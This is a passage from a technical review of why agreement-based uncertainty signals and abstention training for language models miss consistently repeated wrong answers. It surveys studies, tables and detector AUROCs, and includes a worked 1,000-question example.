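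Asaria and colleagues call confidently wrong answers the method's dominant failure. They report that the model gave a wrong answer that the signal did not flag on 36% of all questions, and they note that the method trains the model on these answers. That figure must come from a more lenient threshold than the main comparison used, since the trained models there answered fewer than one question in ten incorrectly.

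Other methods from 2026 have gone back to using reference answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores several samples against the correct answer before deciding how strongly to train on each question. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as FiSCoRe, write in *Purging the Gray Zone* that methods based on correctness or uncertainty often fail when a model's confidence does not match its accuracy. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on labelled answers, then fine-tune the model only on the quarter of questions where the probe gives the clearest result. On TriviaQA, the Llama model's reliability score was 77.1 with this method, compared with 74.4 with R-Tuning.

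*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning method, treats the aluminum case in the opposite way from FiSCoRe. It checks whether any of the sampled answers is correct. If one is, correct answers get a reward of +1, and errors and abstentions get −1. If none is, abstentions get +1 and answers get −1. A model that always says "aluminum" would therefore get a higher reward for abstaining, but the algorithm can reinforce abstention only if the model abstains in at least one sample. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on Natural Questions, its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7% and its correct answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%.

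Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee success, however. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with rewards that depended on correctness and found no consistent gains from the variations they tested. A separate model trained to accept or reject the answers did better on TriviaQA. It accepted 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the share of errors among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, it still scored below a system that never answers.

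### Do consistent falsehoods survive the training?

No published study appears to have measured how often a model abstains on questions it consistently answers wrong, before and after agreement-based training. Tjandra and colleagues' distance measure and An and Xu's reliability score both count all wrong answers together, so a model could improve on both by declining only the questions it answered inconsistently.

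The nearest evidence comes from training with correct answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, divide errors by how strongly the model believes them. An error counts as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. They measure confidence in five ways, of which agreement among samples is only one, so delusions and consistent falsehoods overlap without being identical. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replacing every wrong answer with "I don't know", and varied the proportion of such targets from 10% to 90%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA were:

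| Share of questions refused | Delusions | Other errors | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, prompt permits "I don't know" | 4.3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Trained, 10% "I don't know" targets | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| Trained, 50% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% |
| Trained, 90% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% |

Training made the model refuse far more of its delusions, but it still refused them less often than other errors at every proportion. The same was true of the Qwen and Mistral models. Much of the increase came from refusing more questions of every kind. The untrained model got 69.3% of the questions right, so the version that refused 56.9% must have refused more than a third of the questions it used to answer correctly. On Natural Questions, the Llama model refused delusions slightly less often than questions in general at eight of the nine proportions.

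This experiment used "I don't know" as the target for delusions as well as for other errors. Agreement-based training would instead train the model to give any delusion that it repeats in every sample. Such delusions would probably remain after training at a higher rate than they did here, but nobody has tested this.

Tests of filters support the same conclusion. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) applied several certainty thresholds to errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the answer. Every method missed many of these errors, and sampling missed the most. *HACK* (2025) also tests sampling, prompts and probes on high-certainty errors. Both papers tested detectors on models that had no abstention training, so the results show which errors would get the wrong training target, but not what a model would do after learning from those targets.

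The claim that training misses consistent falsehoods therefore rests on the labelling rule and on detector tests. A trained model might still decline to state some of them. Fine-tuning does more than store a table of questions and targets, and Tjandra and colleagues found that their models could not fit the training set exactly. If scattered errors are common on questions about obscure chemistry, a model may learn to be cautious about the whole subject, including questions on which it would have repeated one wrong answer. It may also decline to state a falsehood only because it has learned to decline most questions, as the Llama model did on SciQ.

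An experiment could separate these possibilities by sorting new questions, before training, into three groups according to whether the model's answers are unanimous and correct, unanimous and wrong, or scattered. It would then measure how often the trained model abstains on each group. The important comparison is between the two unanimous groups. If the model abstains on 30% of the questions in both, it has become more cautious but no better at recognising its consistent falsehoods.

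## Why a consistent falsehood passes the test

In the formula U = F(S), the score depends only on how the samples match one another. Ten samples of "aluminum" therefore get the same score whether the answer key lists aluminum or magnesium, and agreement-based training uses the same target in both cases. A different F would not help, because its inputs would still be identical.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that as the number of samples grows, agreement approaches the probability of the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that is unanimously wrong therefore scores higher on agreement than one that is right but less consistent. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe most uncertainty scores as a form of clustering. These scores measure how tightly a model's answers group together, and answers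 can group tightly around a falsehood.

This happens in practice when a prompt leaves out a definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on questions whose correct answers depend on a special meaning of a word. If the prompt omits that meaning, the correct answer can change while the samples stay the same. Disagreement across ten samples, the entropy of the votes and stated confidence all gave little warning of the resulting errors. One system's own confidence score detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66 on three sets of questions, but it worked well once the prompt included the definition.

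One objection is that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes, so a model that is sure of a falsehood should get a high confidence score. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research, but reply that researchers already grade these scores against correctness, and that a score which accurately measures confidence in a falsehood does not protect the user. Such a score could help to make a model honest but not truthful, as Evans and colleagues use those terms.

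Agreement can rule out errors if we know something about how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose the most common wrong answer never gets more than half the total probability of all wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 50%, so any answer that does must be right. In general, Khanbayov and Kurban show that if the leading wrong answer gets at most 1/L of that total, an answer with a probability above 1/L is correct. If one falsehood gets the entire total, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough to show that an answer is correct.

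They estimated L for three models that answer questions about charts, using charts drawn by a program so that the correct answers were known. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Many questions would therefore need a higher threshold. Estimating L also requires an answer key.

### What more samples add

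Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compare two measures of accuracy as a model answers each question more times. The chance that at least one answer is correct keeps rising, as long as the model can produce the correct answer at all. But the accuracy of the majority vote levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. On the other questions, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

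Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast this happens. If the most common answer is wrong and has probability u, and the correct answer has probability v, the chance that a vote over b samples returns the correct answer is at most

(1 − (√u − √v)²)^b.

If a model answers "aluminum" 90% of the time and "magnesium" 10%, the expression in brackets is 0.6, so the chance that a vote over ten samples returns "magnesium" is at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. When the correct answer is the more likely one, a similar bound shows that voting removes errors at the same kind of rate.

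Li and Long drew nine answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A wrong answer was more common than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but was outnumbered by a wrong one on 6.6% of all problems. On most of the other problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared in nine attempts. The figures include problems where the winning wrong answer had only a small lead, so they are not counts of consistent falsehoods.

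Some methods stop sampling once they calculate that the leading answer is almost certainly the model's most common one. *CITE* (2026) gives such a guarantee and states that it applies to the model's distribution of answers, not to whether those answers are correct.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split prediction error into bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and variance, which is the spread around that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to repeated samples from one fixed model. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick the same wrong option, and variance is the tendency to switch between options.

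With squared error, the split shows which part of the error agreement can measure. Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer, let f be the same kind of list for one sampled answer, and let p be the list of the model's answer probabilities. The expected error is

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − p‖² + (1 − Σp²).

Computing the squared bias, ‖y − p‖², requires y. The variance, 1 − Σp², is the chance that two independent samples disagree, and it does not contain y.

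A model that always answers "aluminum" has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0. A model that spreads its answers evenly over ten wrong metals has a squared bias of 1.1 and a variance of 0.9. Both are wrong every time and have a total error of 2, but only the second has variance that a sampling method can detect.

### The case for agreement: semantic calibration

The argument so far holds the samples fixed and changes the answer key. But a model's samples are connected to the correct answers, because the model learns from text that is often accurate. The best defence of agreement as evidence of accuracy relies on this connection. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text should make a base model's agreement rates match its accuracy.

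A model is semantically calibrated when its confidence, measured as the share of its answers that have the most common meaning, matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would make no errors at 100% confidence, so it would have no completely consistent falsehoods.

The mechanism is that pretraining penalises a mismatch. Suppose a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on a large group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If all the other answers count as one alternative, the average loss is

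−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats.

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, an easy improvement that training should produce. The incentive is much stronger near certainty. If the model gives 99% to answers that are right 90% of the time, lowering the probability to 90% reduces the loss from 0.470 to 0.325, a saving about six times as large. Pretraining therefore penalizes overconfidence most at the high level of agreement where abstention training is most vulnerable.

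The model can make this correction only if it can predict its own answers. To make "aluminum" less likely in all its wordings, it has to adjust the probability of the first token by the right amount, before it has written anything. To do that, it must estimate how often it will end up answering "aluminum", but not whether that answer is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove that a small addition to the model could make the correction if the model can already estimate its own answer probabilities. To connect these results, they assume that pretraining does not leave easily learned improvements unused. This assumption is plausible, and they treat the whole mechanism as a conjecture to test.

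They derive three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Post-training by reinforcement learning or preference optimisation can break calibration, because these methods do not penalise mismatched probabilities in the same way.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because a model that has to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts.

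Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, asking for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, written reasoning. In all, they ran more than 650 evaluations.

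Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so a model can be calibrated without being accurate. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. *DiCal* (2026) likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and overconfident afterwards.

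Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration and, unexpectedly, made base models underconfident on grade-school problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right but often led by a small margin, so a rule that abstains below a high level of agreement would discard many correct answers. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on these easy problems and overconfident on the harder set.

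Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict, from a grade-school problem alone, how its model's answers would be distributed. When an add-on predicted badly, the model was usually poorly calibrated too, and most of those cases involved step-by-step reasoning.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. Across two model sizes and five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%.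 So a reasoning model may be wrong less often, but its samples are more likely to agree when it is wrong. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more scattered as reasoning gets longer, because they compared longer with shorter reasoning, not reasoning with none.

### What calibration leaves open

Semantic calibration explains why agreement works as well as it does, but it protects abstention training less than it seems to, because it holds only for groups of questions. If a model assigns 99% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions and one answer is wrong, pretraining doesn't push it to lower its confidence across the group. Pretraining could correct the one error only if the model could distinguish that question from the other 99.

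The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and say that miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory. This exception matters because misconceptions are an obvious source of consistent falsehoods.

Abstention training usually starts from a post-trained model, such as the Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Tjandra and colleagues used, and the theory does not predict calibration for such models. The fine-tuning does not restore calibration, because its targets are the model's own answers instead of text that other people wrote. By contrast, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward based on reference answers to train a model so that agreement among its answers tracks correctness.

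The size of the blind spot is therefore the error rate when all or nearly all of a model's answers agree. This rate can be large, and a developer has to measure it for each model and type of question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi notes that this figure is less reliable because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact model version. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls agreement "graded evidence of correctness, never certification"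 and reports accuracies of 42% to 83% when agreement is high.

### A ledger of 1,000 questions

A made-up example shows how this error rate affects the results of training. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its samples agree on the right answer for 500 questions and on a wrong answer for 60. The samples disagree on the remaining 440, and the model's actual answer is right on 120 of those. Ideal abstention training would make the model decline all 440 and keep answering the other 560.

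| | Before training | After ideal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 560 |
| Right answers | 620 | 500 |
| Scattered errors | 320 | 0 |
| Consistent falsehoods | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 62% | 89% |
| Consistent falsehoods as a share of errors | 16% | 100% |

This is a real improvement, since errors fall from 380 to 60, although the model also gives 120 fewer right answers. But the model repeats each remaining error every time it is asked the question, so asking again will not expose it. A user who sees the model decline 44% of questions may reasonably trust its answers more, even though about one in nine is wrong.

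The ledger's proportions are realistic for at least one kind of model. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage. Stable wrong answers made up 4.9% of all its cases and 13.4% of the errors, compared with 6% and 16% in the ledger. In nearly all of these stable errors, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

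Common performance measures are barely sensitive to the 60 falsehoods. A detector that flags exactly the 440 scattered questions has an AUROC of 0.82, although it catches none of the 60. Ideal training lowers Tjandra and colleagues' accuracy-engagement distance from 0.380 to 0.356. If the model also declined all 60 falsehoods, it would make no errors, but the distance would only fall to 0.354. The distance depends mostly on the 500 questions that the model no longer answers correctly, whether it declines them or gets them wrong.

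Chen and colleagues argue that detectors can score well on average by catching the easier errors, which hides this problem. They propose measuring how many errors a detector catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. In the ledger, a detector that flags all unanimous answers would catch the 60 falsehoods but also raise 500 false alarms.

### Unanimity produced by the sampling settings

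Not every unanimous error in an experiment is a settled one. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.8. At temperature 1, fifteen samples will all contain that answer 0.8¹⁵ of the time, or about 3.5%. Now lower the temperature to 0.5, and suppose there are only two possible answers, each one token long. The software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the leading answer's share becomes

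0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

All fifteen samples then agree about 40% of the time (0.94¹⁵). If the other 20% is split equally among four answers rather than given to one, the figure rises to 79%, because squaring shrinks small probabilities the most. Longer answers don't follow this calculation exactly, since temperature applies to each token separately.

Sampling at a low temperature can make even a calibrated model appear to have many consistent falsehoods. If such a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 1,000 two-answer questions, about 200 of those answers are wrong. With fifteen samples per question, all fifteen would agree on the wrong answer for about 7 of those 200 questions at temperature 1, and for about 80 at temperature 0.5. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors they counted may come from models that put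 a fair amount of probability on another answer.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports a related effect, in which lowering the temperature made answers vary less but introduced bias. As the temperature approaches zero, all the samples become the same, and Chen and colleagues point out that the AUROC of a sampling method then often falls to 0.5.

Small samples exaggerate agreement at any temperature, because the majority share is measured on whichever answer happened to be most common in the sample. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group in ten samples averages 62%. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this upward bias occurs for every model that is not completely unanimous. They recommend using the share of matching pairs instead, which estimates the chance that two samples match without this bias.

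Developers can remove much of this false unanimity by sampling at temperature 1 and drawing more samples. If the model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.8, it will appear in all of 50 samples about once in 70,000 attempts. But if the model gives a falsehood a probability of 0.999, all 50 samples will still agree about 95% of the time.

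## How common consistent falsehoods are

Tan and colleagues counted consistent falsehoods in nine post-trained models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-72B, on questions from TriviaQA and SciQ. Their rule requires all sixteen answers to match, fifteen of them sampled at temperature 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers against the references, and a manual check disagreed with it on only one of 300. The counts leave out refusals. On TriviaQA they were:

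| Model | Consistent errors | Scattered errors | Consistent share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
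| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

From the 14B to the 72B Qwen model, scattered errors fell by 36% while consistent errors barely changed. From the 8B to the 70B Llama model, scattered errors fell by 54% and consistent errors by 21%. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors at every step in model size in both families.

Tan and colleagues say that the number of consistent errors stays stable or rises slightly as models get larger. That fits SciQ better than TriviaQA, where the number rises steeply among the small models and then levels off or falls. The paper also gives conflicting counts for Qwen2.5-7B, with 6,531 consistent errors in one place and 4,638 in another. If the lower figure is correct, the Qwen count is nearly flat from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

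Small models make few consistent errors partly because they rarely give the same answer sixteen times, right or wrong. Larger models give more unanimous answers, and most of the additional ones may well be correct. The counts don't give the error rate among unanimous answers, because the procedure draws the fifteen extra samples only for questions the model got wrong. A large model's unanimous answers could be more reliable than a small model's even though consistent falsehoods make up a larger share of its errors.

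The count of consistent errors drops steeply over the first few samples and levels off after about ten, so drawing more samples beyond that has little effect. The low temperature is a bigger concern because it makes unanimous answers more common.

### How well detectors find them

Tan and colleagues also tested four kinds of detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B. For each model and question set, they built one test in which all the wrong answers were consistent errors and another in which they were all scattered. The number of wrong answers was the same in both tests, as was the number of right answers.

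The token-probability detector averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The self-assessment detector shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability the model gives to "True". Semantic entropy uses ten sampled answers. The probe, here a small neural network, was tested on questions from the dataset that supplied its training data and on questions from the other dataset.

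| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: consistent | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: scattered | Average of all eight tests: consistent | Average of all eight tests: scattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Self-assessment | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

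Semantic entropy has the largest drop, but much of it follows from how the test was built. Suppose every wrong answer has zero entropy because its samples all agree, and a share q of the right answers has some disagreement. A wrong answer can then never look more suspicious than a right one. Ties count as half, so

AUROC = (1 − q) / 2.

An AUROC of 0.46 corresponds to disagreement on 8% of the right answers. It reflects how varied the right answers are, and any score based purely on agreement would do equally badly. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, although the formula cannot give a value above 0.5, possibly because the ten samples used for scoring were different from the fifteen used for sorting.

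The drops for self-assessment and the probe are more informative, because selecting only errors that the model repeats every time does not force these methods to fail. Both still got worse in every test. Token probability is an intermediate case, because a model that gives the same answer sixteen times has usually given it a high probability too.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations do not carry enough information to detect consistent errors, and they improve detection by adding a second model's activations. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a probe that ranks three out of four pairs correctly on an unfamiliar question set is using some relevant information, although it would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. The right answers in these tests also include some on which the samples disagreed. A test closer to the problem of abstention training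 would compare unanimous wrong answers with unanimous right ones, since a well-trained model would still give both.

### Agreement and token confidence

Agreement and token probability don't always match. If a model spreads its probability over a hundred wordings of "aluminum is the lightest", each wording is improbable even though they all mean the same thing. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses these two measures to sort errors into four cells, whose initials form its name, and lists the methods that should be able to detect the errors in each cell. A judge here is a language model that reviews another model's answer.

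| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High token confidence | **Drift**: a different confident error each time. Agreement scores or a judge. | **Entrenched**: the same confident error each time. Only a judge with independent training. |
| Low token confidence | **Confabulation**: a different unsure error each time. All three methods. | **Knotted**: the same unsure error each time. Token confidence or a judge. |

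The consistent falsehoods are in the right-hand column. Token probabilities could show which of them are Knotted, but they would not reveal an Entrenched falsehood, where a model puts, for example, 99% of its probability on the single word "aluminum".

Drift can occur because the confidence axis does not always show the probability of the answer itself. If it did, several different answers could not each score 90%. Chauhan tries five confidence scores and uses whichever works best for each model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, that was self-assessment, and a model can rate each of several incompatible answers as true.

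The experiments tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four sets, with five samples per question at temperature 1. On TriviaQA, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama but only about 0.65 for the other two models. The AUROC for token confidence was 0.79 for Llama and about 0.67 for the other two. GPT-4o and Gemini answered over 80% of the questions correctly, compared with Llama's 59%. Their errors were fewer but harder to detect, as one would expect if a larger share of them were consistent.

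Chauhan reports the share of all responses in each cell, including correct ones, so these shares are not error rates, but they can be used to calculate the minimum share of errors that were consistent. On HaluEval, a set of questions meant to provoke false answers, 74.2% of GPT-4o's responses were in the two high-agreement cells and 29.8% were correct. Even if every correct response was in those cells, 44.4% of all responses were both wrong and consistent, which is 63% of the errors. The same calculation gives at least 67% of errors for Gemini and 49% for Llama.

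These minimums are high partly because "agree" means much less than unanimity here. The threshold for agreement is whichever value best separates right from wrong answers in each experiment. For Llama on HaluEval, thresholds of about 0.11 and 0.31 worked almost equally well, and both are far below full agreement. Strict marking also raised the minimums, since an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference text.

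On SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer, between 88% and 93% of the three models' responses contained none of the phrases that Chauhan counted as expressing uncertainty. *DECK* treats these responses as confident fabrications. It places 62% of Llama's responses, 72% of GPT-4o's and 71% of Gemini's in the Entrenched cell. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores tested had an AUROC below 0.5, and self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 0.68 on TriviaQA. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of methods that use only outputs.

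The evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini repeat fabrications is, however, weak. The agreement score chosen for both models was exact text matching, which gave zero for every response. The sorting rule still classed every response as agreeing, because none fell below the threshold. Chauhan accepts that this makes the Knotted share an artefact, but the Entrenched share has the same problem, since only token confidence separated the two cells. The Llama result does not have this flaw. For all three models, the low AUROCs show that the scores could not identify responses that expressed uncertainty, which is a different task from telling true answers from false ones.

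A test of Llama's activations showed a partial exception to the blind spot. A probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on SelfAware scored 0.43 at the last layer, no better than guessing, but 0.63 at layer 8 of 32. The 95% confidence interval for layer 8, corrected for testing four layers, was 0.51 to 0.73. Only 36 of the 500 responses counted as correct, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the model contains some relevant information that does not reach the last layer in a form the probe can use.

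*DECK* also reports consistent errors about obscure subjects on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. About 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's responses about rarely viewed subjects were Entrenched, compared with 13% of Llama's. Chauhan explains that when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes falls back on a common answer such as "politician" and repeats it with confidence, rather than giving a different guess each time.

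Results on PopQA give mixed support to the claim that a judge catches errors that agreement scores miss. When GPT-4o judged Llama's wrong answers, 72% of its disagreements with the agreement score were on high-agreement answers, where the judge caught errors that the score had missed. When Llama judged GPT-4o's wrong answers, 70% of the disagreements were on confabulations, which agreement scores flag by definition, so the judge missed those errors.

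### How many errors are confident

How common consistent falsehoods appear to be depends heavily on how one measures confidence. Xu and colleagues applied several measures to the same responses to count delusions, which are errors where the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in correct answers. The table gives delusions as a share of all errors on TriviaQA. Stated confidence is the model's own numerical rating of its confidence, here obtained with the first of the two prompts they tried.

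| Model | Agreement | Token probability | Self-assessment | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.2% | 32.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% | 20.8% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.9% | 23.4% | 71.9% | 29.8% |

Only the agreement column bears directly on consistent falsehoods. It supports the trend in Tan and colleagues' counts, since delusions by agreement make up a higher share of errors for the larger model in each family. As a share of all questions, however, they do not reliably rise or fall with model size. Between the smaller and larger Llama models, they rose from 5.8% to 9.2% on TriviaQA and from 11.1% to 22.0% on Natural Questions. Between the Qwen models, they fell from 12.8% to 10.4% on TriviaQA and from 19.4% to 10.7% on Natural Questions.

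The threshold also varies by model. If a model's correct answers average 80% agreement, a wrong answer with 85% agreement can count as a delusion, but if they average 99%, a wrong answer must be nearly unanimous to count as one. This makes models harder to compare and means that some delusions would count as scattered errors under Tan and colleagues' rule.

Combining measures still leaves many delusions. When Xu and colleagues used agreement and token probability together, 40.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on TriviaQA and 33.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's counted as delusions.

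### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK*, by largely the same group of researchers, study a narrower kind of error, in which a model confidently gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK*, they ask a plain version of each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. If all six answers are correct, they treat the model as knowing the answer. They then ask again with a different prompt, such as one that adds an instruction to be accurate, and look for errors.

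The models then answered 4% to 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, prompt and question set. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

To check that the model had the knowledge, the researchers shifted its activations towards the pattern typical of correct answers by adding a vector to them. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. The knowledge test therefore seems to separate two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

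*HACK* reports that models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of their wrong answers to questions they knew the answers to. This range covers three measures of certainty, but only semantic entropy is based on agreement among sampled answers. The other two are the probability of the first token and the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's. For the base version of Mistral-7B, 18% of these errors on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions counted as certain by first-token probability, compared with 11% and 20% by semantic entropy. For the post-trained version, the two measures gave similar results, and the semantic entropy figures were 23% and 31%.

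These percentages apply to a small group of errors. The base Mistral model could correctly answer 31% of the Natural Questions, but it got about 9% of those wrong under the ordinary-sounding prompts, and its semantic entropy was low on 20% of these errors. Multiplying the three percentages puts these low-entropy errors at about 0.6% of all questions. This estimate is rough because the last two figures come from different selections of prompts.

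The 9% to 43% figure also leaves out the aluminum error. A model that always says "aluminum" fails the knowledge test because none of its six answers is correct. The Mistral model gave no correct answer in six attempts on 64% of the questions in Natural Questions, so most of its consistent falsehoods are probably in that group. Both papers set aside confident errors of this kind.

A consistent error can affect abstention training even if it appears under only one prompt. If the training prompt triggers the wrong answer "Arctic fox" in every sample, that answer becomes the target, even though the model answers correctly under another prompt. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the sets of low-entropy errors under two different prompts overlapped by 18% on average, compared with 6% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlap is greater than chance would produce, but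 most of these errors still depend on the prompt.

Larger models and post-training did not remove the problem. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, certainty in errors was about the same for Gemma-2-27B as for the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher. Under one prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

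### False claims that follow other false claims

All these experiments used short answers. In a long answer, each sentence becomes part of the context for the next, so a model that has written one false claim may write others that fit it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects these later claims. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked the claims by searching the web. The analysis compared the first claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later claims in that run.

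| Model | Semantic entropy, first false claim | Semantic entropy, following false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on later claims than on first claims. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first claims. A false claim was more likely after another false claim than after a true one, by a factor that rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the largest.

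A plausible explanation is that the first false claim determines what the model writes next. If a biography has already given the wrong profession, the model may consistently add a wrong employer to match, even if its answers would vary when asked about the employer separately. But the comparison covers only false claims. If entropy falls just as much on true claims later in an answer, semantic entropy could still rank false claims above true ones just as well. The result shows that a fixed entropy threshold would miss more of the later errors, but it does not give an AUROC for them.

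### Newer models

None of these studies measured consistent falsehoods in the strongest models of late 2026. They examined errors in models from 2025 or earlier, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 491 concepts, but it measured a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it later evaluates that answer. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical test. This is a correlation across ten models, and it does not show how often their repeated answers are wrong.

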